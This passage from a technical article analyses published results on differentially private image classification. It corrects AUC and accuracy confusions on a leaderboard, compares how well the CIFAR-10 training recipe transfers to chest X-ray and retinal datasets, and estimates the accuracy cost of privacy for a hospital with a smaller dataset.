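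The series from De and colleagues combines results from two networks under the name "Wide-ResNet". The 56.8% at ε = 1 comes from the WRN-16-4, and the accuracies at ε = 2, 4 and 8 come from the WRN-40-4, which scored 56.4% at ε = 1. The 0.4-point difference is too small to affect a ranking, but the four points do not show how one network's accuracy changes with ε.

The leaderboard's ScatterNet entry contains a larger error. It lists "55.18% AUC" at ε = 3, but the paper's tables give 55.18% as an accuracy, which is a different measure from AUC (the area under the ROC curve). It is also the result before normalisation. The same tables show 68.3% with normalised features and 69.2% after further changes, close to the 69.3% that Tramèr and Boneh had reported for this kind of model. The ScatterNet entries for retinal photographs seem to have the same problem. At ε = 8, the leaderboard lists an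 AUC of 57.3% for the version with a small convolutional network, while the paper reports 67.4%.

The verification column was empty for every entry in January 2026. Until that changes, a listing shows only that somebody submitted a result.

### AUC and the 99.75% zero-shot result

AUC depends only on how often positive examples score above negative ones. Suppose a model gives two cats "cat" scores of 0.45 and 0.40, and two dogs "cat" scores of 0.30 and 0.10. The cat has the higher score in all four cat–dog pairs, so the AUC is 100%. But a program that answers "cat" only when the score exceeds 0.5 would call all four animals dogs, for an accuracy of 50%. If the first dog had scored 0.42 instead of 0.30, its score would have been higher than one of the cats' scores, and the AUC would have been 75%.

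Computing an AUC for each of the ten classes against the other nine and averaging the results usually gives a much higher number than accuracy. When a model mistakes a cat for a dog, accuracy counts a full error. The mistake has little effect on the AUC for cats, because the image's cat score is still higher than the near-zero cat scores of almost every ship and truck.

This explains an odd notation in the paper. Mokhtari and colleagues state that they use accuracy for CIFAR-10, but they print unexplained pairs such as 99.75 (94.57) for classifiers built on CLIP. The only sensible reading is that the first number is an AUC and the number in brackets is an accuracy.

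Their text then describes 99.75% as the zero-shot *accuracy* of ViT-G/14, a large CLIP-style model, and the leaderboard repeats it. *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) reported a zero-shot accuracy of 98.2% for a model with the same architecture and training collection. That is 180 mistakes on the test set, while 99.75% would be 25. The 99.75% is therefore almost certainly an AUC. It might also belong to another model, since the same number appears in their tables for the smaller ViT-B/16 after private training.

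The leaderboard's other zero-shot entry probably has the opposite error. It gives ViT-B/16 an AUC of 87.14%, but *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports a zero-shot accuracy of 91.6% for that network. A model that accurate should have an AUC well above 87%, so 87.14% is more likely an accuracy from less effective text prompts.

A zero-shot accuracy of 99.75% would be higher than every private CIFAR-10 result. The corrected figure of 98.2% is slightly lower than the best private results (98.8% for ViT-G/16 and 99.0% for BEiTv2), though still higher than De and colleagues' 96.7%.

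### Repeating the CIFAR-10 recipe on medical images

Mokhtari and colleagues also tested whether De and colleagues' techniques work on other kinds of images. They used CheXpert and EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs for detecting diabetic eye disease that is about one-sixth the size of CheXpert. At ε = 3, they added the five techniques in the original order, keeping each one only if it helped. Their models were ScatterNets and small classifiers on CLIP features, not Wide-ResNets. They ran each experiment three times.

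The table shows results for a ScatterNet with a small convolutional network. Each number is the change from the previous best result, in accuracy points for CIFAR-10 and AUC points for the medical images.

| Technique | CIFAR-10 | CheXpert | EyePACS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best form of normalisation | +13.1 | +1.8 | +9.3 |
| Batches of 4,096 instead of 1,024 | −1.8 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Weight standardisation | +0.7 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
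| Up to 8 augmentations per image | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Parameter averaging | −1.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

Only normalisation clearly helped on all three datasets. Most of the other changes in score were under one point, and many could be due to chance because the standard deviation between runs was as high as about 0.6 points. Augmentation, which had added 7.2 points to De and colleagues' WRN-40-4, lowered the AUC on both medical datasets.

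The paper concludes that progress on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to medical images. But in the CIFAR-10 column, two of the techniques also failed once the model was a ScatterNet. The change of model may therefore explain the failure to carry over as much as the change of images does. Augmentation, for example, helps a ScatterNet less because its fixed filters already average each response over a neighbourhood.

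Another problem with the test of larger batches is that they also reduced the number of updates. Every run made 20 passes through the data, so quadrupling the batch size cut the updates to a quarter. With batches of 4,096, a run made about 240 updates on CIFAR-10 and 180 on EyePACS, but 1,090 on CheXpert, the only dataset where larger batches helped the ScatterNet. De and colleagues, by contrast, had retuned the number of updates for each batch size. When Mokhtari and colleagues trained the ScatterNet on EyePACS for more passes, larger batches helped there too.

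The classifiers trained on CLIP features gave similarly mixed results. Larger batches helped in most of the CheXpert experiments, but they reduced one EyePACS classifier's AUC from 73.0% to 68.5%. Augmentation usually helped on CheXpert and usually hurt on EyePACS. A developer with medical images should therefore test each technique in the CIFAR-10 recipe, retuning the number of updates each time.

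### How large the gap is on other datasets

The same Wide-ResNet has a much larger accuracy gap on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues trained the WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-100 with De and colleagues' recipe and got 44.2% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 66.7% with clipping but no noise. DP-RandP raised these accuracies to 55.0% and 71.7%, a gap of 16.7 points, compared with 6.4 on CIFAR-10.

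CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has only 500 examples and a weaker signal relative to the noise. Tang and colleagues suggest that noise is also more likely to move an image across a class boundary when there are more classes. But they reused their CIFAR-10 settings, and they expect that longer training could narrow the gap.

Comparing gaps across datasets is difficult because guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 50% when the measure is AUC. One remedy is to ask how much of the reference model's lead over guessing the private model loses:

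(A_ref − A_priv) / (A_ref − A_guess).

The table applies this to networks trained from scratch at ε = 8. It includes DermaMNIST, a small set of skin-lesion photographs on which Tang and colleagues trained a nine-layer network at ε = 7.42. About two-thirds of its images show ordinary moles, so a classifier that always answers "mole" is about 67% accurate. The medical X-ray and retinal scores are AUCs, and the rest are accuracies.

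| Dataset | Guessing | Private | Reference | Gap in points | Share of the lead lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 79.5% | 88.9% | 9.4 | 12% |
| CheXpert | 50% | 78.7% | 87.3% | 8.6 | 23% |
| DermaMNIST | 67% | 74.1% | 77.3% | 3.2 | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 44.2% | 66.7% | 22.5 | 34% |
| EyePACS | 50% | 57.7% | 62.0% | 4.3 | 36% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 39.2% | about 77% | 38 | 49% |

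CIFAR-10 has the smallest loss by this measure, although three of the other datasets have smaller gaps in points. The comparison is rough because the references for the CIFAR datasets and DermaMNIST kept the clipping, and the others probably didn't. Using the ordinary WRN-16-4's 94% as the reference would raise CIFAR-10's share to 17%, still the lowest. People have also spent far more effort tuning private training for CIFAR-10 than for the medical datasets.

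The EyePACS results show why the benchmark needs a rule for choosing the non-private reference. Private training lowers the from-scratch network's AUC by only 4.3 points, but that network learned little even without privacy. The best published non-private AUC, which Mokhtari and colleagues list in the same table, is 95.1%, more than 37 points above the private result.

### ImageNet from scratch

Early private training on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gave very low accuracy. Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, trained a ResNet-18 for ten passes over the data and got 3.7% accuracy at ε = 4.6 and 6.9% at ε = 13.2.

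They also kept the clipping and reduced the noise until ε was about 10^15, which provides no privacy. Accuracy rose to 56.4%, close to the 58.7% from ordinary training for the same number of passes. In this experiment, clipping therefore accounted for about 2 points of the gap and noise for nearly 50. Noise was also the larger cause on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, but by a much smaller margin.

Pre-training the network on the scene photographs of Places-365 raised its accuracy to 47.9% at ε = 10. The abstract compares this with 75% for "the same network without privacy", a gap of 27 points. But the network is a ResNet-18, which reaches 70.8% without privacy in the paper's table, so the gap is about 23 points. The abstract seems to have used the accuracy of the larger ResNet-50, which is 75.3%.

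Better training methods later raised the from-scratch accuracy at ε = 8 to 32.4% and then 39.2%. In 2023, Tang and colleagues reached 39.4% by privately training only a linear classifier on features from a vision transformer pretrained on computer-generated images. Their run takes about five hours on one GPU, while Sander and colleagues' takes four days on 32 GPUs. At ε = 1, the linear classifier's accuracy falls to 26.5%. An ordinary non-private ResNet-50 reaches about 77%, nearly 38 points more than the best of these results.

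### Small gaps on medical images

Berrada and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a large gap on medical images can be avoided. Besides CheXpert, they used MIMIC-CXR, a set of about 377,000 chest X-rays. For both, they pre-trained an NFNet-F0, a convolutional network without batch normalisation, on the 14 million photographs of ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned it on the X-rays. For ImageNet and Places-365, they used larger networks of the same family, pre-trained on Google's JFT collection. All the private results are at ε = 8.

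| Dataset | Private | Same pre-trained model without privacy | Gap | Gap to the best published result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert (AUC) | 89.2% | 90.0% | 0.7 points | 3.8 points |
| MIMIC-CXR (AUC) | 79.5% | 81.1% | 1.6 points | 4.5 points |
| ImageNet (accuracy) | 88.5% | 89.9% | 1.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Places-365 (accuracy) | 58.2% | 60.8% | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |

The gaps grow at stricter privacy levels. At ε = 1, the model is 3.6 points behind its non-private version on CheXpert and 4.7 points behind on MIMIC-CXR.

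Mokhtari and colleagues got much weaker results when they fine-tuned a Wide-ResNet on CheXpert after pre-training it on the shrunken version of ImageNet. Its AUC was 82.6% at ε = 8 and 87.6% without privacy, so the private NFNet beats even the non-private Wide-ResNet. The NFNet was pre-trained on about ten times as many public images, and the two groups also tuned their models differently. Berrada and colleagues used very large batches and tuned the noise multiplier but not the clipping norm. Mokhtari and colleagues searched over clipping norms and kept the learning rate, batch size and number of passes fixed. For a given ε, fixing the batch size and number of passes also fixes the noise multiplier, so their search left out the settings that had mattered most to Berrada and colleagues.

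This weakens the claim that progress on CIFAR-10 doesn't transfer. Berrada and colleagues credit their results partly to large batches and parameter averaging, both from the CIFAR-10 recipe. A recipe can evidently transfer if somebody retunes it and starts from a strong enough network.

A pre-trained model that does well on CIFAR-10 won't necessarily do well on medical images. At ε = 1, the Wide-ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet scores roughly 3 points below the best comparable non-private networks on CIFAR-10. On EyePACS, its AUC at ε = 1 is 69.3% (the paper's text gives 71.0%), and the 69.3% figure is 14.3 points below the same model without privacy. The EyePACS gap shrinks to 2.8 points at ε = 8.

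Berrada and colleagues also tested whether privacy harms some patients more than others, as the earlier work on underrepresented groups would suggest. They grouped the MIMIC-CXR patients by combinations of age, sex and race, and compared each group's AUC with the whole population's, averaging over 20 runs. The differences between groups were about as large for the private models at ε = 8 as for the non-private ones. Berrada and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found larger disparities because the private models in those studies had poor overall accuracy. But the differences varied more for small groups, and they caution that the result may only hold for groups above some minimum size.

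### Estimating the gap for a new dataset

Training on fewer private images requires more noise. If the batch size, number of updates and ε stay the same, σ has to grow roughly in proportion to the sampling rate, according to the approximation for ε in the first section. A dataset one-fifth as large has five times the sampling rate, so it needs about five times the noise.

The WRN-16-4 reached 79.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with σ = 3.0. A hospital with 10,000 scans instead of 50,000 images would need σ ≈ 15 for the same batch size, number of updates and ε. That is more noise per update than in the CIFAR-10 run at ε = 1, which used σ = 10 and scored 56.8%. For this hospital, CIFAR-10's gap at ε = 1 is probably a better guide to training from scratch than its gap at ε = 8. With 224,000 scans, as in CheXpert, the same approximation gives σ ≈ 0.7.

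Public pre-training can outweigh this effect, but the benefit depends on the images. At ε = 8, it raised the Wide-ResNet's AUC by 23 points on EyePACS but only 4 on CheXpert. Zero-shot performance doesn't predict the benefit well. Without training on any private images, ViT-G/14 scores 59.1% on CheXpert and 50.7% on EyePACS. The EyePACS score is no better than guessing, even though pre-training helped the Wide-ResNet most on that dataset.

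A trial on similar public images is more reliable than extrapolating from CIFAR-10. A hospital with 10,000 chest X-rays could draw 10,000 images from CheXpert, choose a pre-trained network, and fine-tune it once without privacy and once with differential privacy at the ε it plans to use. The trial would use none of the hospital's privacy budget, and it would measure the accuracy gap on the same kind of image and with the same amount of noise.
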